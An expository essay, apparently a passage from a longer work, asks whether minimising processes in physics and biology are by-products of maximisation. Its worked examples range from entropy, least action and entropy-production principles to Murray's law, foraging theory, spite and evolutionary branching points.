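The maximum-entropy principle applies to isolated systems, whose energy cannot change. The minimum-energy principle applies when entropy is constant, which requires energy to leave the system as work and not as heat. For example, take two blocks at 400 K and 225 K, each of which needs 100 joules to warm by one degree. If they touch while isolated from everything else, both end at 312.5 K. Their total energy is unchanged, and their entropy rises by about 8.2 J/K. If a perfect engine instead runs on the temperature difference between them, both end at 300 K. Their total entropy is unchanged, and they lose 2,500 joules of energy, which the engine delivers as work. In both cases, the blocks reach equilibrium when their temperatures are equal.

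One can derive the energy principle from the entropy principle by contradiction. Suppose a system is in equilibrium but does not have the lowest possible energy for its entropy. Then one could take some energy out as work without changing the entropy, and put the same amount back as heat. Adding the heat would restore the system's original energy but raise its entropy. The original state would therefore not have had the greatest entropy for its energy, which contradicts the entropy principle.

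The argument also works in reverse. If a system's entropy were not the greatest possible for its energy, one could let the entropy rise at constant energy, then remove heat until the entropy returned to its original value. The system would then have less energy than at the start, so its original energy was not the minimum for that entropy.

### Free energy

Most systems on Earth are neither isolated nor connected to perfect engines. They exchange heat with surroundings that stay at roughly the same temperature. For a system with fixed temperature T and fixed volume, the useful quantity is the thermodynamic free energy,

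F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy and S its entropy. If the energy changes by ΔU, the surroundings receive −ΔU as heat, so their entropy changes by −ΔU/T. The change in total entropy is therefore

ΔS − ΔU/T = −(ΔU − TΔS)/T = −ΔF/T

Total entropy rises by the fall in free energy divided by the temperature. For example, if the free energy of a system at 300 K falls by 600 joules, total entropy rises by 2 J/K.

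A system can also gain energy as it approaches equilibrium, provided that total entropy rises. A kilogram of ice absorbs about 334,000 joules as it melts at 273 K, so its entropy rises by about 1,220 J/K. A room at 293 K loses only about 1,140 J/K by supplying this heat, so total entropy rises and the ice melts, even though liquid water has more energy than ice. A freezer at 263 K would lose about 1,270 J/K by supplying the same heat. Melting would then lower total entropy, so water freezes there instead.

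### Why the ball stops

Suppose someone releases a 1 kg ball and it comes to rest in a bowl one metre below. It has lost 1 × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8 joules of potential energy, which friction has turned into heat. If the bowl and the air are at 300 K, this heat adds 9.8/300, or about 0.033 J/K, to their entropy.

Boltzmann's constant is so small that dividing 0.033 by it gives about 2.4 × 10²¹. The number of possible arrangements of the molecules has therefore grown by a factor of e to that power, a number with about 10²¹ digits. The laws of motion would allow the heat to gather under the ball and throw it back up to where it started, but so few arrangements would lead to this that nobody will ever see it happen.

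Without friction, the ball would swing back and forth for ever, passing through the lowest point at its highest speed. Gravity alone therefore does not minimise the ball's potential energy. The energy also has to go somewhere from which it is very unlikely to return.

Not all of the energy has to become heat. If a cord over a pulley connects the ball to a 0.99 kg counterweight, the ball can lift the counterweight a metre while sinking a metre itself. The counterweight gains about 9.7 joules, leaving only 0.1 joules for heat, so entropy rises by a hundredth as much as before. A heavier counterweight would reduce the rise further, but with one as heavy as the ball, the ball would not start moving. The rise in entropy can therefore be as small as one likes, but the ball cannot come to rest lower down without some rise.

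Gravity pulls on air as it does on the ball, but air does not settle on the ground. A nitrogen molecule would have the least potential energy there. But the molecules have far more possible arrangements when they are spread out, and each needs very little energy to rise. At a uniform 300 K, the density of nitrogen would halve only about every 6 kilometres. A heavy ball stays at the bottom because lifting it would take a lot of heat from the surroundings and open up almost no new arrangements. Both outcomes result from the tendency of total entropy to increase.

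### Soap films and local minima

The energy of a soap film is proportional to its area, so a film shrinks until no small change in its shape would reduce its area. The resulting area need not be the smallest possible.

Suppose four pins join two parallel glass plates at the corners of a 3 by 4 centimetre rectangle. Dipping the plates in soapy water leaves a film that connects the pins. Seen from above, the film is a network of straight lines that meet in threes at 120 degrees. There are two ways to connect the pins like this. If the middle line runs parallel to the long sides, the total length is 4 + 3√3, or about 9.20 centimetres. If it runs parallel to the short sides, the length is 3 + 4√3, or about 9.93 centimetres.

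The film can stop in either position. To get from the longer network to the shorter one, the middle line would have to shrink to nothing, so that the other four lines met at one point. The shortest network with that shape is the two diagonals, which total 10 centimetres, so the film would have to grow from 9.93 to 10 centimetres before it could shrink to 9.20. If the plates are a centimetre apart, creating the extra film takes roughly 10¹⁴ times a molecule's typical thermal energy, so random molecular motion will not supply it.

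The number of possible networks grows very quickly with the number of pins, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. Soap films do not solve this problem, because they stop at whichever local minimum they reach. A film stuck at 9.93 centimetres has not reached the greatest total entropy either, since shrinking to 9.20 centimetres would release heat and raise total entropy. If the film is described as maximising entropy, it therefore stops at a local maximum.

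### Least action

The principle of least action concerns whole paths instead of end states. Suppose a particle travels between two given places in a given time. The action of a path is the kinetic energy K minus the potential energy U, added up over the journey:

action = ∫ (K − U) dt

For example, a 1 kg ball is thrown straight up and lands two seconds later. We can compare imaginary paths on which its height after t seconds is a(2t − t²) metres, where a is the peak height, reached after one second. The action of such a path is (4/3)(a² − 9.8a) joule-seconds, which is −27.2 for a peak of 3 metres and −26.1 for a peak of 7 metres. The action is lowest, at −32.0, for a peak of 4.9 metres, which is the height Newton's laws give.

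To see why the two methods agree, add a small deviation εη(t) to a path x(t), where η is zero at both ends so that the deviation does not move them. To first order in ε, the action changes by

ε ∫ (m ẋ η̇ − U′(x) η) dt = −ε ∫ (m ẍ + U′(x)) η dt

where m is the mass, dots mean rates of change and U′ is the slope of the potential energy. (The second form comes from integrating by parts.) This is zero for every possible deviation only if m ẍ = −U′(x) at every moment, which is Newton's second law, since −U′ is the force. So the path that a particle takes is a stationary point of the action. As with x³ − 3x, that alone does not make it a minimum.

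Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, look at the second-order change to find out which kind of stationary point it is. The change is

(ε²/2) ∫ (m η̇² − U″(x) η²) dt

The first term is never negative, and on a short enough path it outweighs the second, because a deviation that returns to zero quickly must change quickly. The action is then a minimum. The action is also a minimum on paths of any length if U″ is never positive, as for the ball thrown straight up near the ground. But if U″ is positive, as in a valley, the second term can outweigh the first on longer paths.

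The harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, is the simplest case. Suppose it takes two seconds to move back and forth once. The table gives the sign and relative size of the second-order change for two deviations, one shaped like half a wave and one like a full wave.

| Length of the path | Half-wave deviation | Full-wave deviation | Stationary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3 | 15 | Minimum |
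| 1 second | 0 | 3 | Borderline |
| 1.5 seconds | −0.56 | 0.78 | Saddle |

Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, gives a short proof that a harmonic oscillator's action is guaranteed to be a minimum exactly when the path takes less than half a period. When the path takes longer than that, some deviations lower the action and others raise it. The time limit is different for other oscillators. Gray and Taylor find that when the potential energy grows with the fourth power of the distance, a path starting from the centre reaches its limit after about 65% of half a period.

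On a globe, the shortest route from the north pole to any point follows a great circle. A route that continues past the south pole still follows a great circle, but it is no longer the shortest, because going down the other side would be shorter. The limit is the south pole, where infinitely many equally short routes meet. Similarly, all the oscillator's possible paths from a given starting point meet again after half a period, however hard the initial push.

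The action is never a true maximum. Gray and Taylor repeat an old argument that one can always increase it by adding tiny, very fast wiggles to the path, which raise the kinetic energy a lot but hardly affect the potential energy. Even Joseph-Louis Lagrange, a founder of the theory, wrote that the action could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor admit making the same mistake.

They also note that a path obeys the laws of motion exactly when the action is a minimum on every short stretch, so the name "least action" is partly accurate. After half a period, the mathematical description of the weight's whole path changes from a minimum to a saddle, but the weight keeps moving by the same law.

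*Optimization in physics* (2013), a blog post, calls least action probably physics' "best-known optimization process". But the particle takes only one path, and the others exist only in the calculation, so it doesn't start on a path with high action and move to one with less. The ball's energy, by contrast, falls over time.

### Light and curved mirrors

A similar principle for light is older. Hero of Alexandria showed that light reflected by a mirror takes the shortest path, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat proposed more generally that light follows the path that takes the least time. Fowler, in *Fermat's Principle of Least Time*, credits Alhazen with an equivalent principle about six centuries earlier.

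Suppose a lamp and an eye are both one metre above a flat mirror and two metres apart. A ray that reflects halfway between them travels 2.83 metres. If it reflected half a metre to one side of the midpoint, it would travel 2.92 metres. But the reflected path is only a local minimum in length, because light also travels straight from the lamp to the eye, a distance of two metres.

With a curved mirror, the reflected route may not even be a local minimum. Physics LibreTexts' *Fermat's Principle* gives the example of a lamp at the centre of an elliptical mirror. Suppose the mirror is one metre from the lamp at its nearest points and two metres away at its furthest. Light returns to the lamp from all of these points because it hits the mirror there at a right angle. The round trip to a nearest point is 2 metres, shorter than for neighbouring points on the mirror, while the round trip to a furthest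 point is 4 metres, longer than for its neighbours.

Physics LibreTexts therefore describes the longer route as a maximum, while Gray and Taylor call it an error to allow maximum times in Fermat's principle. They compare different sets of routes. The 4-metre route is the longest of those that go straight to the mirror and straight back. If routes can also bend along the way, they can always be made longer, so the 4-metre route is a saddle point among all routes.

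Tan, Ranasinghe and Edwards (2014), in *On Principle of Fermat in refraction of light*, try to defend the original principle. They argue that any smooth surface is flat if one looks closely enough, and that on a flat surface the route is a minimum. But this flatness is only a first-order approximation, so it explains why the route is stationary but not what kind of stationary point it is, which depends on the curvature.

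Richard Feynman's explanation of Fermat's principle does not require the travel time to be a minimum. He treated light as travelling along every route. Near a stationary route, neighbouring routes take almost the same time, so their waves arrive in step and reinforce one another. Elsewhere the times differ more, and the waves largely cancel. This explanation applies equally to minima, maxima and saddles. When an elliptical mirror sends light from one focus to the other, every reflected route takes the same time, and light follows them all. *The Maslov correction in the semiclassical Feynman integral* compares this mirror with the oscillator, whose paths also converge at a point.

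### Whether nature has a purpose

These principles once seemed like evidence of design. In the 1740s Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed that nature always uses the least possible action, which he defined as mass times speed times distance, and he took this as evidence of God's wisdom. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had argued earlier that thinking about purposes could help people discover the laws of optics, although he also believed every event had a mechanical explanation.

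Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected to Fermat in 1662 that least time was a moral principle rather than a physical one, because nature acts without foresight. Watkins, on a page at San José State University, likewise calls the minimum principles of optics and mechanics elegant but misleading.

The impression of purpose comes partly from how one sets up the problem. To calculate the action, one must specify where the particle will end up, so it can look as if the particle must know its destination to choose a path. But one can work out the same motion from the particle's starting position and velocity. If a ball leaves the ground with an upward speed of 9.8 metres a second, Newton's law gives its acceleration at each moment, and one can calculate that it lands after two seconds without specifying in advance where it lands.

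The two methods always give the same path, so observing the path could not show that the particle was aiming at anything. The teleological reading also has trouble with saddle points of the action. If a weight's goal were to keep its action low, it would do badly on any path longer than half a period, because some neighbouring paths have less action.

### Producing entropy quickly or slowly

Under the second law, total entropy rises, but the law does not determine how fast. A mixture of petrol vapour and air can sit in a tank for years, although burning it would produce a great deal of entropy. Some physicists have looked for a further principle that governs the rate, and have arrived at both a principle of minimum entropy production and a principle of maximum entropy production.

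Ilya Prigogine proved the minimum principle in 1947. It concerns systems that something keeps out of equilibrium, such as a circuit with a battery. Suppose a battery supplies 3 volts to two resistors in series, of 1 and 2 ohms, both at 300 K. If the voltage across the first is v, the resistors give off

v²/1 + (3 − v)²/2

watts of heat. If v is 2, this is 4.5 watts. The current through the first resistor is then 2 amperes and the current through the second only 0.5, so charge builds up between them and changes v. The circuit settles when v is 1 and both currents are 1 ampere. The heat is then 3 watts, its lowest possible value, and the circuit produces 0.01 J/K of entropy per second, also the lowest possible.

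Prigogine's minimum entropy production theorem requires that flows be proportional to the forces that drive them, as current is to voltage in Ohm's law. Where several flows affect one another, those effects must also be symmetric, a condition that Lars Onsager established for systems near equilibrium. *Energy conversion theorems for some linear steady-states* (2021) gives these conditions and notes that the theorem has been controversial since Prigogine proposed it. According to *Macroscopic constraints for the minimum entropy production principle* (2011), the forces must be small, and small flows are not enough.

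The rule can fail for the same circuit if the resistors are at very different temperatures. Suppose the first stays at 300 K and the second at 600 K, with the same resistances as before. The circuit still settles at v = 1, where the currents balance, and produces about 0.0067 J/K of entropy per second. At v = 0.6 it would produce only 0.0060, because more of the heat would appear in the hotter resistor, where it adds less entropy.

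The maximum principle began with Garth Paltridge's work on the climate in the 1970s. Winds and ocean currents carry heat from the tropics towards the poles. This transport would produce no entropy if they carried no heat, or if they carried so much that the temperatures became equal, because moving heat between places at the same temperature adds no entropy. In an invented example, the tropics would be at 300 K and the poles at 260 K without any transport, and each unit of heat moved cools the tropics and warms the poles by half a degree. Entropy production is then greatest at about 20 units, halfway between none and the 40 that would make the temperatures equal. Paltridge proposed that the real climate is close to such a maximum.

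*Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) extends this to any flow system with many degrees of freedom in which either the flows or the differences driving them are fixed. It acknowledges that the principle lies outside present-day thermodynamics. Roderick Dewar had tried to give the principle a foundation in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* by deriving it from a general method for drawing conclusions from incomplete information.

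Critics found problems with Dewar's derivation. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, argues that near equilibrium Dewar's first version leads to minimum entropy production instead, and that the main derivation in a later paper works only near equilibrium. Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, claims to have found a more serious fault in the result from which Dewar derived everything else. In 2009 Dewar described the principle as an algorithm for turning physical assumptions into predictions. On that view, a wrong prediction is evidence against the assumptions, not the principle, so the principle is hard to test as a law of nature.

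The minimum and maximum principles can both be correct because they compare different things. Prigogine's minimum principle compares different voltages and lets Ohm's law determine the currents. Hans Ziegler's version of the maximum principle fixes the voltages and compares the currents for which the heat given off equals the power supplied. For a resistor of 2 ohms at 6 volts, these are 0 and 3 amperes. The actual current is 3 amperes, which produces more entropy. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) shows that Ziegler's version is equivalent to an older principle of Onsager's called "least dissipation of energy".

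What the surroundings keep constant also matters. Suppose 10 watts of heat flow through a layer of liquid from 400 K to 300 K, producing entropy at about 0.0083 J/K per second. The liquid then starts to circulate, which doubles the heat that flows for a given difference in temperature. If both temperatures are fixed, 20 watts now flow and entropy production doubles. If the flow is fixed at 10 watts and the cold side at 300 K, the hot side cools to 350 K and entropy production falls to about 0.0048 J/K per second. A contributor to nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, says more generally that a system may maximise entropy production, minimise it or do neither, depending on its boundary conditions.

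Prigogine's principle is a theorem that holds only under narrow conditions. *Dissipation in Hydrodynamics from Micro- to Macroscale* (2023) derives a version of it for fluids close to equilibrium, while *Relaxed plasma equilibria and entropy-related plasma self-organization principles* (2008) describes it as unsuitable for strongly nonlinear effects in plasmas. Maximum entropy production has had some success in climate models and elsewhere, but it is still a hypothesis, with no accepted proof that it holds generally.

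Tim Tyler, who said that flowing water optimises entropy, is much more confident in *God's Utility Function*, where he calls maximum entropy production "a genuine universal utility function". He reports Dewar's view that Prigogine's minimum is a special case of the maximum, and defers discussion of the principle of least action. He also argues from the expected utility theorem that if a system seems to maximise two quantities, there should be a single quantity that it really maximises. But that theorem is about preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and a layer of liquid has no preferences.

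### Whether physical minima are by-products

If the side-effect claim is read as an explanation, it requires that energy falls because something else rises. This is well supported for the ball, because without friction entropy does not rise and the ball does not settle. Cases where raising entropy does not lower energy also support the claim. Melting ice gains energy, and air stays far above the ground, as expected if total entropy matters and energy does not matter in itself.

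Callen's two principles are equivalent ways of identifying equilibrium, but entropy has the better claim to explain how a system gets there. The total energy of the ball, the bowl and the air stays constant as energy moves between them, so a fall in total energy cannot be the explanation. Their total entropy does change, and it can only increase.

The claim is much less interesting for free energy, F. At fixed temperature and volume, total entropy equals a constant minus F/T, so it rises when F falls. Calling the fall in free energy a by-product of the rise in entropy describes the same change twice, just as a fall in f is the same change as a rise in −f.

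Even for the ball, it is partly a convention to explain the fall in energy by a quantity that rises. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases with a quantity, later called H by him, that *falls* as a gas approaches equilibrium. In a simplified version, H is the sum of p ln p over the possible states of a molecule, where p is the share of molecules in each state. If 90% of the molecules are in one half of a box and 10% in the other, H is about −0.33. When they have spread out evenly, it is about −0.69. Apart from a constant factor, H is the negative of entropy, so Boltzmann could have said that the ball's energy falls as a by-product of minimising H. Physics supports the claim that entropy, with either sign, explains the energy minimum, but not the claim that maximising is more fundamental than minimising.

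The action fits neither label. It can be at a saddle point, and even where it is at a minimum, no process lowers it. A defender of the side-effect claim can therefore exclude the action, because the claim is only about things that minimise, but can then no longer cite least action as an example of nature's economy.

Prigogine's circuit is harder to leave out, because the heat it gives off does fall to a minimum. When the resistors are at equal temperatures, this minimum is a by-product of Ohm's law and the conservation of charge, neither of which maximises anything. The circuit settles when charge stops building up between the resistors. Entropy explains why each current flows from high voltage to low, but not why the circuit settles where it does, because with resistors at 300 K and 600 K it settles at the same voltage without minimising entropy production. The minimum also cannot be a by-product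 of producing entropy as fast as possible, since the circuit would produce more if v stayed at 2 volts.

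## Minimisation in living things

According to the historical reading of the side-effect claim, minimising systems in nature exist because a maximising process produced them. Biology is the best place to look for support, because kidneys, arteries and feeding habits, unlike a ball in a bowl, arose through a history of reproduction. Many traits do seem to keep some quantity low, and biologists usually explain them by natural selection.

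### Saving time

Schoener's *Theory of Feeding Strategies* (1971) divided foraging animals into time minimisers and energy maximisers. A time minimiser spends as little time feeding as it can while still meeting its energy needs. An energy maximiser keeps feeding and uses the surplus to grow, store fat or reproduce.

Norberg (2021), in *To minimize foraging time, use high‐efficiency, energy‐expensive search and capture methods*, treats minimising feeding time as equivalent to maximising the rate of energy gain. If an animal needs R units of energy and gains r units per hour of feeding, it must feed for R/r hours, which is shortest when r is highest. The equivalence holds only for energy gained per hour of feeding, whereas an energy maximiser may instead maximise energy gained per day.

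Suppose a grazing animal needs 100 units of energy a day. Tall grass provides 25 units an hour, but it is hard to digest, so the animal can absorb at most 120 units a day from it. Short grass provides 12 units an hour, but the animal can absorb up to 150 units a day from it. A time minimiser will eat tall grass for 4 hours and stop, while an energy maximiser will eat short grass for 12.5 hours.

Bergman, Fryxell and colleagues, in *Foraging strategies of subarctic wood bison*, tested whether bison in Canada maximise energy intake or minimise feeding time. They measured how much sedge, a grass-like plant, bison could crop and digest at different stages of its growth. From this they predicted that bison would gain the most energy per day in patches with 10 grams of sedge per square metre, and would meet their needs fastest in patches with 279 grams. They then mowed stands of sedge at different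 times to create patches with different amounts. The bison avoided patches with less than 120 grams and most preferred those with 219. This is below the 279 grams predicted for time minimisers, but much further from the 10 grams predicted for energy maximisers.

Other animals behave differently. A model that assumes animals maximise their daily energy intake predicted the diets of 14 plant-eating species in Montana well, from insects to large mammals. According to *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling*, muskoxen largely behaved in summer as they would if they maximised their energy intake, but in winter they mostly did not.

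Saving time can help an animal reproduce because, as *Case Studies in Ecology and Evolution* points out, predators often catch animals while they search for food. The ecologists James Gilliam and Earl Werner derived a related rule that young animals should live where the ratio of their death rate to their growth rate is lowest. Suppose a young fish must gain 10 grams before it can breed. In one part of a lake it gains 1 gram a week and has a death rate of 2% a week. In another it gains 2 grams a week and has a death rate of 3% a week. The second place is more dangerous, but the fish spends only 5 weeks there instead of 10, so its chance of surviving to breed is 86% instead of 82%.

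The rule assumes that animals can breed at any time. If the fish had to reach breeding size before winter, it might do better to accept a higher ratio to grow faster. Minimising the ratio would then no longer maximise reproduction, so a biologist could test which of the two better predicts what fish do.

Norberg's examples suggest that birds do not save time for its own sake either. His model predicts that birds should search for food in fast ways that use a lot of energy when food is plentiful, and in slower ways that use less when it is scarce. Suppose a bird needs a net gain of 24 units of energy. At food density N, hopping finds N units an hour and uses 1, while hovering finds 2N and uses 8. At a density of 20, the bird needs 45 minutes if it hovers and 76 minutes if it hops, but at a density of 5 it needs 12 hours if it hovers and 6 if it hops. Goldcrests fit the prediction, hovering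 5.29 times a minute in autumn, when prey was abundant, and 0.23 times a minute in early spring, when it was scarce.

Kestrels are harder to describe as time minimisers. In the Netherlands, hunting in flight gave them 11 times as much net energy per hour as hunting from a perch in winter, and 30 times as much in summer. A bird that only wanted to shorten its hunting time would always hunt in flight, but the kestrels spent 19% of their hunting time in flight in winter and 32% in summer. Norberg describes the summer increase as a move towards time minimisation. A natural explanation is that time is more valuable when there are chicks to feed, which would make saving time a means to reproduction.

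### Murray's law

In 1926 Cecil Murray asked how wide a blood vessel should be. It takes more power to pump blood through a narrow vessel, but a wide one holds more blood, which the body has to make and maintain. If blood flows smoothly at a rate Q through a vessel of radius r, then

cost per unit of length = 8μQ²/(πr⁴) + πbr²

where μ is the viscosity of blood and b is the cost of maintaining a unit volume of it. The first term is the power needed for pumping and the second is the cost of the blood. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to r is zero:

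−32μQ²/(πr⁵) + 2πbr = 0

Solving this for Q gives

Q = (π/4)√(b/μ) · r³

so the flow should be proportional to the cube of the radius. When a vessel of radius r₀ splits into branches of radius r₁ and r₂, all the blood that enters must leave through the branches, so

r₀³ = r₁³ + r₂³

Under Murray's law, a vessel of radius 1 should split into two equal branches, each with a radius of the cube root of one half, or about 0.79.

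Murray's law fits poorly in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart. Taylor, Saxton and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of Murray’s law in the coronary arterial circulation*, combined 18 studies of 372 people and 112 animals. They found that flow was proportional to the radius to the power of 2.39. The 95% confidence interval, 2.24 to 2.54, excludes Murray's exponent of 3. At an exponent of 2.39, a vessel of radius 1 splits into two vessels of radius about 0.75. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average may hide real differences between arteries.

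Murray's law fits small blood vessels better than large ones. *Generalized blood vessel models for magnetic nanoparticle-based oncology* gives exponents of 2.0 to 2.3 for the large arteries near the heart and about 3, the value the law predicts, for arteries narrower than a tenth of a millimetre. Murray assumed a steady, smooth flow, which is less accurate near the heart, where blood arrives in pulses. Many plants also follow the law. Researchers at the University of Utah (2003) sliced stems and leaves to measure the tubes that carry water, and concluded that plants and animals had reached the same efficient solution separately.

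Arteries that fit Murray's law poorly may still minimise a quantity other than the one Murray chose. Yunlong Huo and Ghassan Kassab also used a principle of minimum energy, but they considered the whole tree of vessels beyond each branch instead of one junction at a time. They derived an exponent of 7/3, or about 2.33, which is close to the average that Taylor and colleagues found. But *Radius exponent in elastic and rigid arterial models* lists further explanations for exponents between 2.0 and 2.7, including one that minimises drag as well as power. If biologists can find a suitable quantity for any exponent, the claim that arteries minimise something explains very little. Huo and Kassab's law avoids this problem to the extent that their choice of quantity is justified independently of the measurements.

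Even if the right quantity has been identified, selection may not have reached its exact minimum. In Murray's formula, maintaining the blood takes twice as much energy as pumping it when the vessel's radius is ideal. Making the vessel 10% wider raises the total energy use by only about 3%, and making it 10% narrower raises it by about 5%. Such small differences may have little effect on how many young an animal leaves.

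An artery can adjust its width without any part of it comparing the energy use of different widths. The cells that line it respond to the drag of the flowing blood, and if the drag stays high, the artery widens. For smooth flow, the drag on each unit area of wall is 4μQ/(πr³). If every vessel adjusted its width until the drag reached the same value, flow would be proportional to the cube of the radius and the arteries would follow Murray's law. Real arteries don't all have the same drag, which may partly explain why the law fails in some of them.

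### Keeping warm

Human bodies control their temperature in a similar way, by responding to departures from a normal value of about 37 °C. If a person's temperature falls, they shiver and the vessels in their skin narrow. If it rises, they sweat and the vessels widen. A simple model is

dT/dt = −k(T − T*) + d

where T is the body's temperature, T* is the temperature it regulates towards, k is the strength of the response, and d is the rate at which the surroundings warm or cool the body. Without any disturbance, the squared error (T − T*)² falls until it reaches zero, so it is a Lyapunov function. With a steady disturbance, some error remains. If k is 0.5 per hour and a cold room would otherwise cool the body by 0.25 degrees an hour, the body settles half a degree below T*.

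Temperature control is a better example of a minimiser than the artery because the body's responses depend on the error and tend to reduce it. Rising entropy does not explain why the body stays warm, because a corpse in the same room also produces entropy as it cools to room temperature. On the explanatory reading, temperature control therefore seems to be a counterexample to the side-effect claim.

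On the historical reading, a defender can say that selection produced this control system because animals with stable temperatures left more offspring. Fever supports this explanation. T* rises during an infection, so a person can shiver at 38 °C. In 1975 Matthew Kluger and colleagues reported that desert iguanas infected with bacteria were more likely to survive when kept at fever temperatures than at normal ones. If survival sometimes requires a different temperature, selection would plausibly favour animals that can change T*, not just those that stay close to one value.

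Some neuroscientists have proposed, in the free-energy principle, that all of an organism's behaviour reduces a kind of error.

### Spite

Organisms sometimes lower the reproduction of others at a cost to themselves, which biologists call spite. It can look like a case of minimising for its own sake, since neither side gains. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1970 how it could evolve. By his rule, selection favours a social behaviour if

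rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. In spite, b is negative because the recipient suffers harm, so the rule requires r to be negative too. Relatedness can be negative because it measures whether the recipient is more or less likely than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes.

Suppose 20% of a population carry a gene, the actor carries it, and the victim does not. Relatedness is the victim's difference from the average divided by the actor's, so r = (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −0.25. If the act leaves the actor with 1 fewer offspring and the victim with 6 fewer, then rb − c = (−0.25)(−6) − 1 = 0.5, and the gene spreads. The gene would not spread if the victim lost 4 offspring or fewer.

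If an actor cannot tell who carries the gene, spite is likely to evolve only in a small population. In a population of N individuals, the actor's average relatedness to the others is −1/(N − 1). With 10 individuals, the harm to the recipient must be more than 9 times the actor's own loss, and with a million it must be almost a million times that loss. Spite should therefore be rare, except where organisms can direct it at non-relatives.

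The parasitoid wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* provides some of the best evidence. A female lays her eggs in the egg of a moth, and each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical larvae, which develop inside the moth's caterpillar. Some become soldiers, which attack other wasp larvae and die without reproducing. In 2004 David Giron and colleagues reported that soldiers attacked larvae more often the less closely related they were, but that competition for food did not affect the soldiers' aggression.

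Many bacteria release toxins that kill other strains of their own species. In *Escherichia coli*, releasing a type of toxin called a colicin usually kills the cell that makes it. The cell's close relatives survive because they carry a gene for immunity alongside the toxin genes. Lin Chao and Bruce Levin showed in 1981 that in well-mixed liquid, toxin producers had an advantage only if they were already fairly common. In soft agar, where relatives stay close together, producers had an advantage even when they started out very rare, because the space and food freed by the deaths went mainly to their own colony.

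This last point has led to a dispute over whether such behaviour is really spite. In 2006 Laurent Lehmann and colleagues argued that it can also be described as altruism, because the actor sacrifices itself for the relatives who benefit from the victim's absence. In the example with the 20% gene, suppose the population stays the same size, so other members fill any lost places. Carriers fill a fifth of the victim's 6 places, so the gene gains 1.2 copies. A carrier would have filled the actor's lost place but now does so only a fifth of the time, so the gene loses 0.8 copies, leaving a net gain of 0.4. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, because its 0.5 is in units of 1 − 0.2, or 0.8 copies.

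The two descriptions therefore agree about when the behaviour will spread. "Spite" emphasises the victim, while "altruism" emphasises those who fill the victim's place. Either way, harming the victim spreads the gene only because the gene's carriers gain a larger share of the population, so the harm is only a means. Their share rises, but mean fitness does not, as the act's immediate effect is that two organisms lose 7 offspring between them.

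### Evolution towards a fitness minimum

Selection can lead a population to a point where every slightly different type would be fitter. Birch notes that such a point can be stable, in that the population returns to it after a small change in gene frequencies, even though any slightly different mutant can invade. Biologists call these evolutionary branching points because the population can split there into two diverging types.

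In 1998 Stefan Geritz and co-authors gave general conditions for branching. They considered a population in which everyone has trait value x and calculated s(y, x), the growth rate of a rare mutant with trait value y. A mutant identical to the residents neither grows nor declines, so s(x, x) = 0. The slope of s in the direction of y, measured at y = x, shows which way selection pushes the trait. Branching requires three things of a trait value x*:

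- The slope is zero at x*, so selection does not push the trait either way.
- Below x* the slope is positive and above x* it is negative, so small successful mutations bring the population towards x*.
- When the residents are at x*, the second derivative of s with respect to y is positive, so x* is a minimum and mutants on both sides can invade.

Suppose x is the size of a bird's beak, measured from the size best suited to the commonest seeds. The number of birds of one type that the seeds can support, called the carrying capacity, is greatest at x = 0 and falls off as exp(−x²/8), a bell curve with a width of 2. Birds with similar beaks compete most strongly for seeds. The competition between two types falls off with the difference between them as exp(−(y − x)²/2), a bell curve with a width of 1. In the standard model of competition, measured in suitable units of time, the mutant's growth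 rate is

s(y, x) = 1 − exp(−(y − x)²/2) · exp((y² − x²)/8)

At y = x the slope is −x/4, so selection pushes the trait towards 0 from either side. For example, if the residents have x = 1, mutants with y = 0.9 increase at a rate of about 0.028, while those with y = 1.1 decline at about 0.021.

Once the residents reach 0, the mutant's growth rate becomes

s(y, 0) = 1 − exp(−3y²/8)

This growth rate is zero at y = 0 and positive everywhere else. A mutant at 0.5 or −0.5 grows at about 0.09, and one at 1 or −1 at about 0.31. The mutant at 1 has enough suitable seeds for only 88% as many birds, but it faces only 61% as much competition from the residents. The second derivative at y = 0 is 3/4, so all three conditions hold. If the two widths were swapped, the growth rate would be 1 − exp(3y²/8), which is never positive, and the population would stay at 0.

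At every step towards the minimum, a fitter type replaces a less fit one. The population reaches a minimum because each replacement changes the competition that the next mutant faces. The trait is a minimum only in comparison with the mutants that could invade. Mean fitness is not at a minimum there. If fitness is the growth rate, the residents' mean fitness is zero whenever their numbers are steady, whatever their beak size. The carrying capacity is at its maximum at x = 0, so the population is as large as it can be with a single type.

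Michael Doebeli and colleagues observed this splitting in populations of *E. coli* grown on a mixture of glucose and acetate for about a thousand generations. The bacteria use the glucose first and then switch to acetate. Several populations that started from a single type split into one type that switches quickly and another that switches slowly, and each does better when it is rare. This result is expected from branching, but it does not prove that the ancestors first evolved to a fitness minimum.

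Daniel Bolnick put wild stickleback fish in lake enclosures at low and high densities. He reported in 2004 that crowding favoured fish with extreme traits over intermediate ones, so competition can create a fitness minimum in nature. The minimum need not split the population, because in a sexual species parents with opposite extreme traits can have intermediate offspring, which replace those lost to selection unless similar animals tend to mate with each other.

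### The historical argument

The historical case for the side-effect claim in biology can now be set out as an argument:

1. Adapted minimisers, such as thrifty arteries, come from natural selection.
2. Natural selection maximises fitness.
3. Therefore, adapted minimisers are by-products of a maximiser.

The first premise is reasonable because of the word "adapted", since not every minimum inside an organism is an adaptation. For example, a droplet of fat in a cell is round because surface tension minimises its surface area, as it does in a drop of oil in water.

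The second premise is false as a general claim about mean fitness, because selection lowers mean fitness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defender can make the weaker claim that Birch calls conditional maximisation, in which each individual does as well as it can given what the others do. Branching points are a problem for this claim too, because a bird with a different beak would do better than a bird at x = 0, given the beaks the others have.

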